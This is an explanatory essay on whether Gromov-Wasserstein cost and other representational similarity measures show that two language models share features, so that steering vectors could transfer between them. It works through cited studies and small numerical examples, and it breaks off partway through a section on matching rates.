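# Whether representational similarity measures such as Gromov-Wasserstein cost show that two models share features usable for cross-model interventions

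## Activations, features and the inference from similarity to intervention

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare how two neural networks arrange the same inputs internally. Researchers use them to follow how networks learn, to compare training methods, and to test whether networks of different designs arrive at similar solutions. One such measure, the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, compares the distances between points inside one network with the distances inside the other, so it can be computed without knowing in advance which internal states correspond. When two models score as similar, researchers might hope that a tool built to read or change one would also work in the other, even if nobody has studied the second model.

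### Activations and features

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, which can be treated as a point, or vector, in a space with one dimension per entry. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation per token. Researchers who want a single vector for a whole text often take the activation at the last token, because by that point the model has processed everything before it. Running 1,000 film reviews through a model and keeping one layer's activation for each gives 1,000 points, which form that layer's activation cloud for those inputs.

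A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Much work on the internals of language models assumes that many features are directions in activation space, so that moving a point along the direction amounts to adding more of the property. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, is a harmless example with a fair amount of evidence behind it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They wrote template film reviews, filled the gaps with either positive or negative words, and recorded the activations at the adjectives. The simplest of their recipes subtracts the average activation for negative inputs from the average for positive ones:

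$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Four other methods, including clustering and a trained classifier, produced similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was between 0.73 and 0.99. The cosine similarity between any of the five and a random direction was at most 0.024.

A sentiment direction is an average of many positive-negative differences, and individual pairs of texts depart from it a good deal. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 221 invented events, gave each a good and a bad outcome, and had every version written in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average positive-minus-negative difference for new events was close to the direction found on the earlier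 ones, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. For a single pair of texts, though, that direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations without changing them. A linear probe consists of a vector $w$, and its score for an activation $h$ is the inner product $w^{\top}h$. For a sentiment probe, a high score means positive sentiment and a low score means negative. Tigges and colleagues tested their sentiment directions as probes on ordinary web text. They took the tokens with the most extreme scores and had GPT-4 label their sentiment in context. The 78 to 89 per cent agreement between the scores and GPT-4's labels depended on the method used to find the direction.

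A steering vector, by contrast, changes the activations while the model runs:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A deliberate change like this, made to alter the output, is called an intervention. Tigges and colleagues prompted the model with a glowing review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The completions became steadily more negative while staying reasonably coherent. In a tighter test, they replaced only the activation's component along that direction with its value from a review of opposite sentiment. In Pythia-1.4b, with the mean-difference direction, this swap moved the model's preference between positive and negative next words 74 per cent of the way to the opposite on the template reviews, and 27.5 per cent on real review phrases. A random direction moved it by less than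 half a per cent on either.

It is tempting to treat the probe and the steering vector as one object, and steering methods often do reuse a probe. They have different jobs, however. A probe does better if it discounts directions along which texts of the same class vary widely. Suppose positive reviews differ greatly in length, and that the direction for length overlaps with $\Delta\mu$. The best probe then tilts away from length to cut out the noise. In the standard statistical treatment the tilted direction is

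$$w \;\propto\; \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. The tilt improves the reading, but the two classes still differ along $\Delta\mu$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured a whole range of directions between the two formulas in three language models of different families, holding fixed the disturbance that steering caused on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay at least as close to $\Delta\mu$ as the best probing directions did. So a claim that two models "share" a sentiment direction is incomplete until it says whether the direction is for reading or for changing.

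Both tools require someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \;\approx\; b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

The $d_i$ are the dictionary directions, the $a_i$ measure how strongly each is present in this activation, and $b$ is a constant offset. Researchers inspect the texts on which a given $a_i$ is large and try to name the property those texts share. Sentiment might correspond to one direction or to several, such as one for praise of food and another for irritation at delays. Each $d_i$ can also serve as a steering vector.

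### Why a vector cannot be copied between models

GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers per token and Pythia-1.4b's have 2,048, so a sentiment vector from GPT-2 small cannot be added to a Pythia-1.4b activation.

Equal widths would not help much, since the coordinates themselves are arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, state the reason compactly. Take an invertible matrix $M$, replace every activation $h$ at some layer by $Mh$, and build $M^{-1}$ into the layers that follow. If the next operation was multiplication by a weight matrix $W$, the new network computes

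$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh$$

Two models can produce the same outputs from different activations. Suppose a model's activations at one layer have only two coordinates, the first for sentiment and the second for formality. A second model swaps the two coordinates and has its later layers adjusted to match, so it computes the same function. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the activations at that layer makes the first model's text more positive and the second model's text more formal.

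The change of coordinates $h \mapsto Mh$ turns a steering vector $v$ into $Mv$, as it does any displacement of the activations. A probe's score must stay the same, so $w$ becomes $M^{-\top}w$, because $(M^{-\top}w)^{\top}(Mh) = w^{\top}h$. The two rules give the same direction for every vector only when $M$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

Separately trained models do not match exactly, and the matrix $M$ relating their activations has to be estimated. Researchers usually do this by giving both models the same texts, so that they can pair each activation in one model with the corresponding activation in the other. Sadeghi and Becker fit a general linear map plus an offset on neutral sentences. Murphy and Brostow fit only a rotation, using vectors for words that are in both models' vocabularies.

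### Four measures for paired inputs

Two models can also be compared on paired inputs without moving anything between them. The first model's activations form a matrix $R$ with one row per input, and the second's form a matrix $R'$ with the rows in the same order. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues several dozen ways to turn these two matrices into a score, four of which matter here.

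**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience.

$$\mathrm{RSA} = s_{\text{out}}\big(\,s_{\text{in}}(R_i, R_j)_{i<j}\,,\; s_{\text{in}}(R'_i, R'_j)_{i<j}\,\big)$$

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then correlates the two resulting lists. With 1,000 reviews, each list has 499,500 entries. Which transformations of the activations leave the score unchanged depends on the inner function $s_{\text{in}}$, which measures similarity within a model. With Euclidean distance as the inner function and rank correlation between the lists, rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging either model's activations does not change the score. RSA originally used Pearson correlation as the inner function, and with that choice a rotation can change the score.

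**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** also compares tables of pairwise similarities. With each cloud's mean subtracted, let $K = RR^{\top}$ and $L = R'R'^{\top}$. Each entry of these matrices is the inner product of two inputs' activations.

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector, and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling either cloud does not change it.

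**Mutual nearest neighbours** depends only on which inputs are closest to each other in each model. Let $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first model, and $\mathcal{N}'_k(i)$ the same for the second.

$$m_{\text{NN}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}'_k(i)|}{k}$$

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. If neighbours are chosen by cosine similarity, rotating or uniformly scaling a model's activations doesn't change them, but shifting the activations can. The score also stays the same under any distortion that preserves every list of neighbours, however much it rearranges distant points. Some users want this because they think the precise distance between two unrelated inputs carries little information.

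**Procrustes distance** lays one cloud on top of the other.

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F$$

Procrustes analysis rotates the first cloud, with reflections allowed, until it fits the second as closely as possible, and reports the remaining mismatch. Zero means a perfect fit. Rotating or reflecting either cloud beforehand doesn't change the result, but shifting or rescaling it can, so many users first centre both clouds and bring them to a common size. If the widths differ, the narrower activations can be padded with zeros. The minimisation has an exact solution. The best $Q$ is $UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $R^{\top}R'$. This $Q$ is called the Procrustes map, and it can be used to transfer a steering vector from one model to the other, whereas RSA, CKA and mutual nearest neighbours yield only a number.

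| Measure | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform scaling | Unchanged by a shift | Unchanged by unequal stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance inside, rank correlation outside) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CKA (linear) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (cosine) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes distance (plain) | yes | no | no | no |

In an example of the last column, one model places four reviews at the corners of a square, $(\pm1, \pm1)$, with sentiment on the first axis and formality on the second. A second model stretches the formality axis tenfold, placing the reviews at $(\pm1, \pm10)$. A linear probe separates positive from negative reviews equally well in both models, and a later layer that divides the second coordinate by ten would restore the original output exactly. Yet the stretch lowers the CKA between the models from 1 to $101/\sqrt{2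 \times 10{,}001}$, about 0.71.

Klabunde and colleagues describe an old dispute over whether a measure should react to such stretching. One camp argues that it should not, since the next linear layer can always undo the stretch. The other replies that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map is useless when activations have more dimensions than there are inputs, because some linear map then carries almost any cloud exactly onto any other. This camp adds that training is sensitive to stretching, so the differences are real. The four measures above react to stretching, as the second camp recommends.

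### Similar activations and similar use

Klabunde and colleagues separate representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which for them concerns the outputs of whole networks. Interventions call for a narrower notion of function, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, provide it. They cut a network in two at a chosen layer:

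$$f(x) = T(R(x))$$

The representation map $R$ is the part of the network up to the cut, and it produces the activation. The task map $T$ is the part after the cut, and it turns the activation into an output. Two models are functionally similar in this sense if the task map of one can perform its task using the activations of the other. Csiszárik and colleagues test this by stitching, which joins the front of one network to the back of another through a fitted map.

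In the sentiment example, the distinction is between where the reviews' activations lie and how the model uses those positions. RSA, CKA, mutual nearest neighbours and Procrustes distance are computed from activations alone, without using $T$. A steering vector $v$ affects the output only through $T$, since the steered output is $T(h + \alpha v)$.

### From a similar shape to a working intervention

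Many researchers expect the gap to be small. The best-known reason comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of the world, whatever their objective, training data or medium. If that is right, they argued, a simple, easily found function should translate between the internal representations of any two well-aligned models.

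Huh and colleagues argue that capable models converge on similar representations because fewer representations can serve as the number of tasks grows, and because large networks tend towards simple solutions. They compared 78 vision models by mutual nearest neighbours and found that the models that solved more tasks were also more alike. Using images paired with captions, they found that language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models. They acknowledged that the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1, and left open whether the rest was noise or real difference. They also did not expect models to converge fully if their inputs carry different information.

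The idea has spread nonetheless. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find that mainly the agreement about near neighbours remains after they correct for model size. *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2026) uses similarity to guide the choice of components for vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model.

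The Gromov-Wasserstein cost is well suited to comparing two models' point clouds because it uses relations between points and needs no common coordinates, as *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) explains. It comes with a coupling, a table of how much of each point in one cloud goes to each point in the other. Inferring from a low cost between models A and B that A's sentiment vector will steer B takes six steps.

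1. **The cost is low, so the clouds have similar shapes.** Under the best coupling, the distances among the reviews in A nearly equal the distances among their partners in B.
2. **The coupling pairs the right items.** It sends a given review in A to the same review in B, and not to some other review that happens to occupy a similar place in the cloud.
3. **The similarity is specific to shared concepts.** The score is better than a null comparison, meaning the score that the models would get if they shared nothing of the kind under test. For sentiment, this rules out a match that comes from the length of the reviews, or from general properties of high-dimensional clouds.
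4. **The models therefore have the same features.** B also represents sentiment as a direction, and the map that aligns the clouds carries A's sentiment direction onto it.
5. **Later layers use those features in the same way.** B's task map turns a move along that direction into more positive text, as A's does.
6. **An intervention therefore transfers.** A's steering vector, carried through the map and added to B's activations, shifts B's output towards positive sentiment by an amount comparable to the native effect, which is what a steering vector built in B itself achieves.

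## What the Gromov-Wasserstein cost measures

The inference starts from a low Gromov-Wasserstein cost between models A and B. To compute it, a researcher first measures the distance between every two inputs inside each model. If $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$ in A and $b_j$ the activation of input $j$ in B, the two distance tables are

$$D^A_{ik} = \lVert a_i - a_k \rVert, \qquad D^B_{jl} = \lVert b_j - b_l \rVert$$

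The Gromov-Wasserstein cost uses only comparisons between points within the same model, so the two models can have different widths and their inputs don't need to be paired. For example, *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) treats each model's activations as a distribution of points and sets up an unpaired comparison between a large language model and smaller distilled ones.

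The second ingredient is the coupling table $\Gamma$, whose entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight that goes from point $i$ in A to point $j$ in B. Every point has a fixed weight, usually one divided by the number of points, and the rows and columns have to add up to those weights:

$$\sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = p_i, \qquad \sum_i \Gamma_{ij} = q_j, \qquad \Gamma_{ij} \ge 0$$

The fixed sums prevent a coupling from sending all the weight to one point. A one-to-one match of $n$ points has $1/n$ in one cell of each row and column, and zeros elsewhere. Other couplings split a point's weight among several points.

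Now take two matches at once, $i$ with $j$ and $k$ with $l$. If both are good, the distance from $i$ to $k$ in A should be close to the distance from $j$ to $l$ in B. The cost squares the difference, weights it by how much the coupling uses both matches, adds up all the combinations, and takes the smallest total that any coupling achieves:

$$\mathrm{GW}(A,B) = \min_{\Gamma} \sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l} \left(D^A_{ik} - D^B_{jl}\right)^2 \Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}$$

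Some papers multiply the squared difference by ½, and others report the square root of the total cost, so raw numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

### Three words and six matches

Suppose models A and B both contain the words cat, dog and car, each with weight 1/3. In A, the distance between cat and dog is 2, between cat and car 4, and between dog and car 5. In B, the same distances are 3, 4 and 5. Under a one-to-one match, every pair of words enters the sum twice, once in each order, with weight 1/3 × 1/3 each time, so the cost is 2/9 of the sum of the three squared differences in distance.

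| Match from A to B | Squared differences (cat-dog, cat-car, dog-car) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| every word to itself | 1 + 0 + 0 | 2/9 |
| cat and dog swapped | 1 + 1 + 1 | 6/9 |
| dog and car swapped | 4 + 1 + 0 | 10/9 |
| cat to car, dog to cat, car to dog | 4 + 1 + 4 | 18/9 |
| cat to dog, dog to car, car to cat | 9 + 1 + 1 | 22/9 |
| cat and car swapped | 9 + 0 + 4 | 26/9 |

The correct match has the lowest cost, 2/9, all of which comes from the cat-dog distance. Splitting words among several partners can't lower it. With Euclidean distances, the cost never curves upwards along a straight line between two couplings, so it is lowest at one of the ends. Therefore, when two clouds have the same number of equally weighted points, some one-to-one match always reaches the minimum.

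### What a cost of zero means

Facundo Mémoli, who introduced this distance, proved that the cost is zero exactly when some function $f$ from A's points to B's points preserves every distance and carries A's weights over to B's. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (2019) shows that this also holds for squared Euclidean distances.

Matching each point $i$ with $f(i)$ makes every difference in the sum zero, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose the cost is zero. Then any two matches that the coupling uses preserve distance. If the coupling split a point $i$ between $j$ and $j'$, the distance from $j$ to $j'$ would equal the distance from $i$ to itself, which is zero, so $j$ and $j'$ would be the same point. The coupling therefore sends each point to a single point, so it defines a function.

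The condition on weights matters too. *Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance for structured objects* (2018) gives the example of two clouds, each with two points one unit apart. The weights are ½ and ½ in one cloud, and ¼ and ¾ in the other. The distances match, but no function can carry the weights over, because a point's weight would have to be split. The lowest achievable cost is 3/8. This mismatch could arise with word vectors weighted by frequency, but not with equal numbers of distinct, equally weighted reviews.

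For Euclidean activation clouds, a distance-preserving match $f$ is always a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift. A cost of zero therefore means that, once both clouds are centred, a Procrustes map fits the pairs in the coupling perfectly. The theorem allows $f$ to match a review's activation in one model to a different review's activation in the other.

The cost between separately trained models won't reach zero, and the theorem gives no threshold below which a cost counts as low. It does show that the square root of the cost is a proper distance between clouds. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) states that two clouds count as the same if their points can be matched in a way that preserves distances and weights. It also states that the triangle inequality holds, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

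A small positive cost is an average, so it can hide large local errors. If 1,000 reviews are matched one to one, each review takes part in about 0.2 per cent of the ordered pairs. A handful of sarcastic reviews could therefore be in completely different places in the two models and barely change the cost. This makes the overall cost a poor guide to whether a sarcasm vector would transfer between the models.

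### Searching for the best coupling

It is possible to check every match between three words, but 1,000 reviews have far too many possible matches. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, notes that finding the best one-to-one match is essentially the quadratic assignment problem. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

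Solvers instead improve a coupling step by step. Given the current coupling, they compute how badly each possible match $i$ to $j$ would fit with the matches already in place. For the squared difference this is

$$\hat{C}_{ij} = \text{terms that don't depend on } \Gamma \;-\; 2\sum_{k,l} D^A_{ik}\,\Gamma_{kl}\,D^B_{jl}$$

The solver then holds $\hat{C}$ fixed and finds the coupling with the lowest total cost, which is an ordinary optimal transport problem and much easier to solve. It moves all or part of the way to that coupling, recomputes $\hat{C}$, and repeats until the coupling stops changing.

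In the three-word example, a natural starting point puts equal weight, 1/9, in every cell. The first step then amounts to ranking the words by their total distance from the others. The totals for cat, dog and car are 6, 7 and 9 in A and 7, 8 and 9 in B. The rankings agree, so the solver finds the correct match in this first step.

A solver can fail if it starts from a different coupling. Suppose it starts with cat and dog swapped, at a cost of 6/9. As weight shifts gradually towards the correct match, the cost rises to 16/9 at the halfway point before falling to 2/9. A solver that accepts only improvements will never leave the swapped match, because it is a local minimum, a coupling that no small change can improve. A problem with suboptimal local minima like this one is called non-convex. In this example, all six one-to-one matches are local minima, including the worst one, at 26/9.

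The usual remedy is to run the solver from many random starts and keep the coupling with the lowest cost. This makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The cost of any coupling is an upper bound on the true minimum, so a low cost shows that the minimum is low. A high cost may mean that the clouds have different shapes or that the solver got stuck in a local minimum.

A second remedy is entropic regularisation, which changes the objective itself:

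$$\text{cost}(\Gamma) - \lambda H(\Gamma), \qquad H(\Gamma) = -\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij}$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when the weight is spread more evenly, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the entropy term favors even spreading. Each inner transport problem then has a unique solution, which the Sinkhorn algorithm finds quickly by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until they have the required sums.

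Regularisation biases the result towards blurred couplings, even when an exact match exists. For example, a cloud of two points one unit apart has a true cost of zero when compared with itself. If regularisation leaves a tenth of each point's weight on the wrong partner, the cost of the resulting coupling is 0.18. Blurring can also make the matches less accurate. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola translated English words into Russian, raising the regularisation strength $\lambda$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ cut accuracy from 45.1 to 26.1 per cent. For Spanish, the same change lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

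Sample size is the other practical limit. In full, the sum has $n^4$ terms, or a trillion for 1,000 reviews. Expanding the square reduces each iteration to roughly $n^3$ operations, so doubling the number of reviews still makes each iteration take about eight times as long. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could fit 20,000 words into the memory of a personal computer. Many researchers use only a sample of their inputs. Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, drew 1,000 of about 3,600 inputs and cut the time per comparison from two minutes to five seconds. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) proposes training a pair of embeddings that give the transport costs directly, so that new samples require solving one transport problem instead of a sequence. It tests this on synthetic distance-preserving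 transformations and data from single-cell biology.

### Scale and the choice of distance

The cost depends on the scale of the distance tables. Suppose a third model is an exact copy of A with every activation doubled. Its distances are 4, 8 and 10, and the lowest cost between it and A is 10, several times the cost of the worst match between A and B. Dividing each table by its own mean reduces the cost to zero.

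The search can also do badly when the two distance tables have different ranges. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested it on a difficult set of word vectors, trained on texts that were not closely comparable across languages. With the raw tables, they got 12.5 per cent of English-Spanish translations right. Normalising both tables to the same range raised this to 37.6 per cent, and raised English-Finnish accuracy from 6.8 to 18.3 per cent. It also removed most of the sensitivity to $\lambda$, which makes sense because a fixed $\lambda$ blurs the coupling more when the distances are small.

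Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also found that cosine distance gave consistently better translations than the alternatives they tried. For two activations rescaled to length one, $u$ and $v$, cosine distance has a simple relation to Euclidean distance:

$$1 - \cos\theta = 1 - u^{\top}v = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - v\rVert^2$$

Choosing cosine distance amounts to discarding the length of every activation and comparing squared distances between the directions, so two activations $h$ and $2h$ become one point. A cost of zero then means that the directions match up to a rotation or reflection. *Comparison Results for Gromov-Wasserstein and Gromov-Monge Distances* (2022) covers measures of this kind, under which different points can be at distance zero. A cloud with one point and a cloud containing $h$ and $2h$ have zero cost between them, although their points can't be matched one to one. This looser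 relation is called weak isomorphism.

The better choice depends on the purpose. Cosine distance may suit word translation because the length of a word's vector has little to do with its meaning. Length matters for steering, because how much an added vector changes the activations depends on its length relative to theirs. Cosine distance is also sensitive to shifts, as it was for nearest neighbours. A reported cost is hard to interpret without knowing which distance and normalisation were used.

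### The number and the proposed dictionary

A Gromov-Wasserstein computation produces a cost and a coupling, and the inference from similarity to shared features uses them at different steps. The cost is a single number that measures how much A and B differ in overall shape. The coupling lists, for each item in A, its likely counterpart or counterparts in B.

Only the coupling $\Gamma$, not the cost, can help move a steering vector between models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola fit a Procrustes map without known pairs by taking the singular value decomposition of $R^{\top}\Gamma R'$ instead of $R^{\top}R'$. A correct one-to-one coupling gives the same map as known pairs would. A wrong coupling still gives a rotation, but it may map the sentiment direction in A to an unrelated direction in B.

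To check the dictionary, researchers need items whose true counterparts they know but have hidden from the solver. The matching rate is the share of those items that the coupling assigns correctly. In the three-word example, the correct matching has a rate of 1 and the cat-dog swap has a rate of 1/3, although both have low costs compared with the other four possible matchings.

Sometimes a few true pairs are available from the start. Fused Gromov-Wasserstein can use them by adding a direct penalty $M_{ij}$ for matching $i$ with $j$:

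$$\min_{\Gamma}\;(1-\beta)\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\Gamma_{ij} \;+\; \beta\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\left(D^A_{ik}-D^B_{jl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ij}\Gamma_{kl}$$

The original purpose was to compare structured objects whose points have their own attributes as well as distances to each other. Setting $\beta$ to 1 recovers the plain version. For known pairs, a researcher can set $M_{ij}$ to zero for the true partner and to a large value for every other partner, and leave the unlabelled items neutral. In the three-word example, knowing only that car goes with car rules out four of the six matches and leaves two, with Gromov-Wasserstein costs of 2/9 and 6/9.

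A fair matching rate excludes the pairs that the researcher supplied. With enough known pairs, fitting a Procrustes map to them directly would be simpler, so the fused version is most useful when few true pairs are known.

### What its uses have tested

Word translation is the most direct test of the coupling. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, computed couplings without any translations, and checked the results against bilingual dictionaries. From English, they translated 81.7 per cent of words correctly into Spanish, 81.3 into French, 71.9 into German and 45.1 into Russian. A Procrustes map fitted to 5,000 known word pairs scored 81.2, 81.2, 73.6 and 51.7. For closely related languages, the distances alone were nearly enough to replace the dictionary. Accuracy fell for more distant languages and less comparable texts. On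 the harder data, English to Finnish reached 18.3 per cent, against 33.5 for a competing method that also used no translations.

The cost had much weaker support. It tracked translation accuracy closely while the solver was running, so it helped show whether a search was making progress. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also used it as a distance between languages, based on the 2,000 most common words in each. As expected, the Romance languages were close together and Chinese was far from everything else. But English was about equally far from German and French, even though the couplings translated French considerably better. Russian was fairly close to the Romance languages, and the two researchers could only conjecture why. The comparison also used fixed vectors, one per word, so there were no later layers to steer.

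Gao and colleagues used the cost to group the layers of a single network. To test it on a case with a known answer, they first trained a small three-block model in stages, so that its blocks learned three nested sums one after another, each reduced to its remainder after division by a fixed number. They then compared the activations at 93 places in the model with the true intermediate results. As expected, the cost was lowest at the output of the first block for the first sum and at the output of the second block for the second sum. For the final sum, nine places tied at about 0.04, including the outputs of both the second and third blocks, so the cost left the location of the third stage ambiguous.

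Gao and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative. The costs between its 12 blocks showed a boundary around block 9, and a clustering algorithm separated blocks 1 to 8 from blocks 9 to 12. CKA produced similar groups, though with more variation inside them. Before fine-tuning, when the model did no better than chance, the blocks hardly differed. This suggests that the later blocks changed most during fine-tuning. It is less clear that the groups compute different functions, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach assumes the distances reflect functional similarity. The distribution of pairwise distances also began to change at block 9, so a change in the scale or spread of the activations might explain part of the boundary.

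Comparing a model with the brain is even further removed from interventions. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared the layers of OPT-2.7b, a language model, with fMRI scans of six people reading 243 sentences. The cost fell steadily in deeper layers, suggesting a growing resemblance. When Parra removed the model's information about word order, the cost spiked in the middle layers instead.

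Parra reports the cost but not the coupling, so readers cannot tell whether the solver matched each sentence's brain response with the model's representation of the same sentence. The study's main control was a set of models trained on protein sequences, which predicted brain responses very poorly (scores of at most 0.03, against 0.23 for the weakest language model). But Parra computed Gromov-Wasserstein costs only for OPT-2.7b, so this control does not cover the cost. In a regression relating the study's measures to each other, CKA had a statistically significant coefficient and the Gromov-Wasserstein cost did not ($p = 0.1$). These results are too weak to support the conclusion that the cost independently proves a shared structure.

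The most direct comparison with CKA is a small pilot by Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They took 256 passages, averaged the activations over each passage, and divided each layer's Euclidean distances by their mean. They computed CKA and the Gromov-Wasserstein cost for every pair of layers within a model. Only CKA used information about which activations in the two layers came from the same passage. The rank correlations between the two measures were −0.86 in Pythia-410M, −0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. The sign is negative because a high CKA and a low cost both indicate similarity.

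The two measures' rankings of layer pairs agreed closely in one model but only moderately in another. The setting was also favourable, because each layer in these models adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so neighbouring layers share much of their content by construction. Two separately trained models don't share a residual stream. The pilot didn't test whether the couplings matched passages correctly, or whether either measure predicted anything about the models' behaviour.

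Gahtan and colleagues kept CKA for their main analysis because they could derive the value it would take for a stack of layers if every layer added something unrelated to what came before. They knew of no such formula for the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, so they had no calibrated way to say when a cost was low.

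## Whether the coupling pairs the right items

Suppose that in both models cat and dog are 1 apart, and car is 3 from each. Matching every word to itself has a Gromov-Wasserstein cost of 0 because the two distance tables are identical. Swapping cat and dog also has a cost of 0 because the distances stay the same. The other four one-to-one matches pair car with an animal, and each has a cost of 16/9. Minimizing the cost therefore matches car correctly but can't determine which animal is cat and which is dog.

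The swap is a global minimum, so more random starts or a perfect solver wouldn't rule it out. Averaging the two matches doesn't help either, because a coupling that splits cat and dog evenly between each other has a Gromov-Wasserstein cost of 2/9.

An intervention has to use one coupling. Suppose both models place the words in a plane, with cat at $(-\tfrac12, 0)$, dog at $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and car about 2.96 above the midpoint. The correct coupling gives a Procrustes map that leaves every vector unchanged. The coupling that swaps cat and dog gives a reflection that reverses the horizontal axis. A steering vector $(1, 0)$, which moves cat to dog in model A, then becomes $(-1, 0)$ and moves dog to cat in model B. The vector $(0, 1)$, which moves animals towards vehicles, is mapped correctly under either coupling. Both couplings have a Gromov-Wasserstein cost of zero, so a wrong coupling can ruin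 one intervention and leave another intact without raising the cost.

### Symmetric and nearly symmetric clouds

The triangle is a case of a general rule. Let $Q$ be a rotation or reflection that carries A's centred cloud exactly onto B's, and let $S$ be a symmetry of B's cloud, meaning a rotation or reflection that only moves its points onto one another. Then $Q$ followed by $S$ also carries A's cloud onto B's, and the corresponding coupling also has zero cost. A steering vector $v$ from A could become either of two vectors in B:

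$$Qv \quad\text{or}\quad SQv$$

They agree only if $S$ leaves $Qv$ where it is. Otherwise the distances give no reason to prefer one over the other.

This could happen with sentiment. A researcher might write 500 positive template reviews and make a negative version of each by changing a few words. If each negative review were represented as the exact mirror image of its positive version, a coupling could match every positive review to its negative counterpart without raising the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, and the transferred steering vector would make B's text more negative. Real reviews are less regular, and Du and colleagues found that the shared sentiment direction accounted for less than half of the difference between most pairs of texts. Such irregularities can break the symmetry only if both models share them.

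When the distances in the two models don't match, the wrong coupling can have the lower cost. Suppose that in A the distance from cat to car is 3 and from dog to car 3.1, while in B these two distances are reversed. Matching each word to itself costs about 0.004, and swapping cat and dog costs zero. If the gap in cost between the true coupling and its rivals is smaller than the ordinary differences between two separately trained models, any of these couplings may have the lowest cost.

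Large clouds contain many milder near-symmetries. Swapping the partners of two almost identical reviews barely changes the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, but it also barely changes the resulting Procrustes map, so steering would still work. Swapping the partners of whole groups of reviews, such as all the hotel complaints and all the restaurant complaints, is more damaging.

### Matching rates for 93 colours

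The matching rate tests the pairing itself. Where a coupling splits an item's weight among several partners, the one with the most weight counts as its match:

$$\text{matching rate} = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{\, i : \arg\max_j \Gamma_{ij} = \text{true partner of } i \,\big\}\Big|$$

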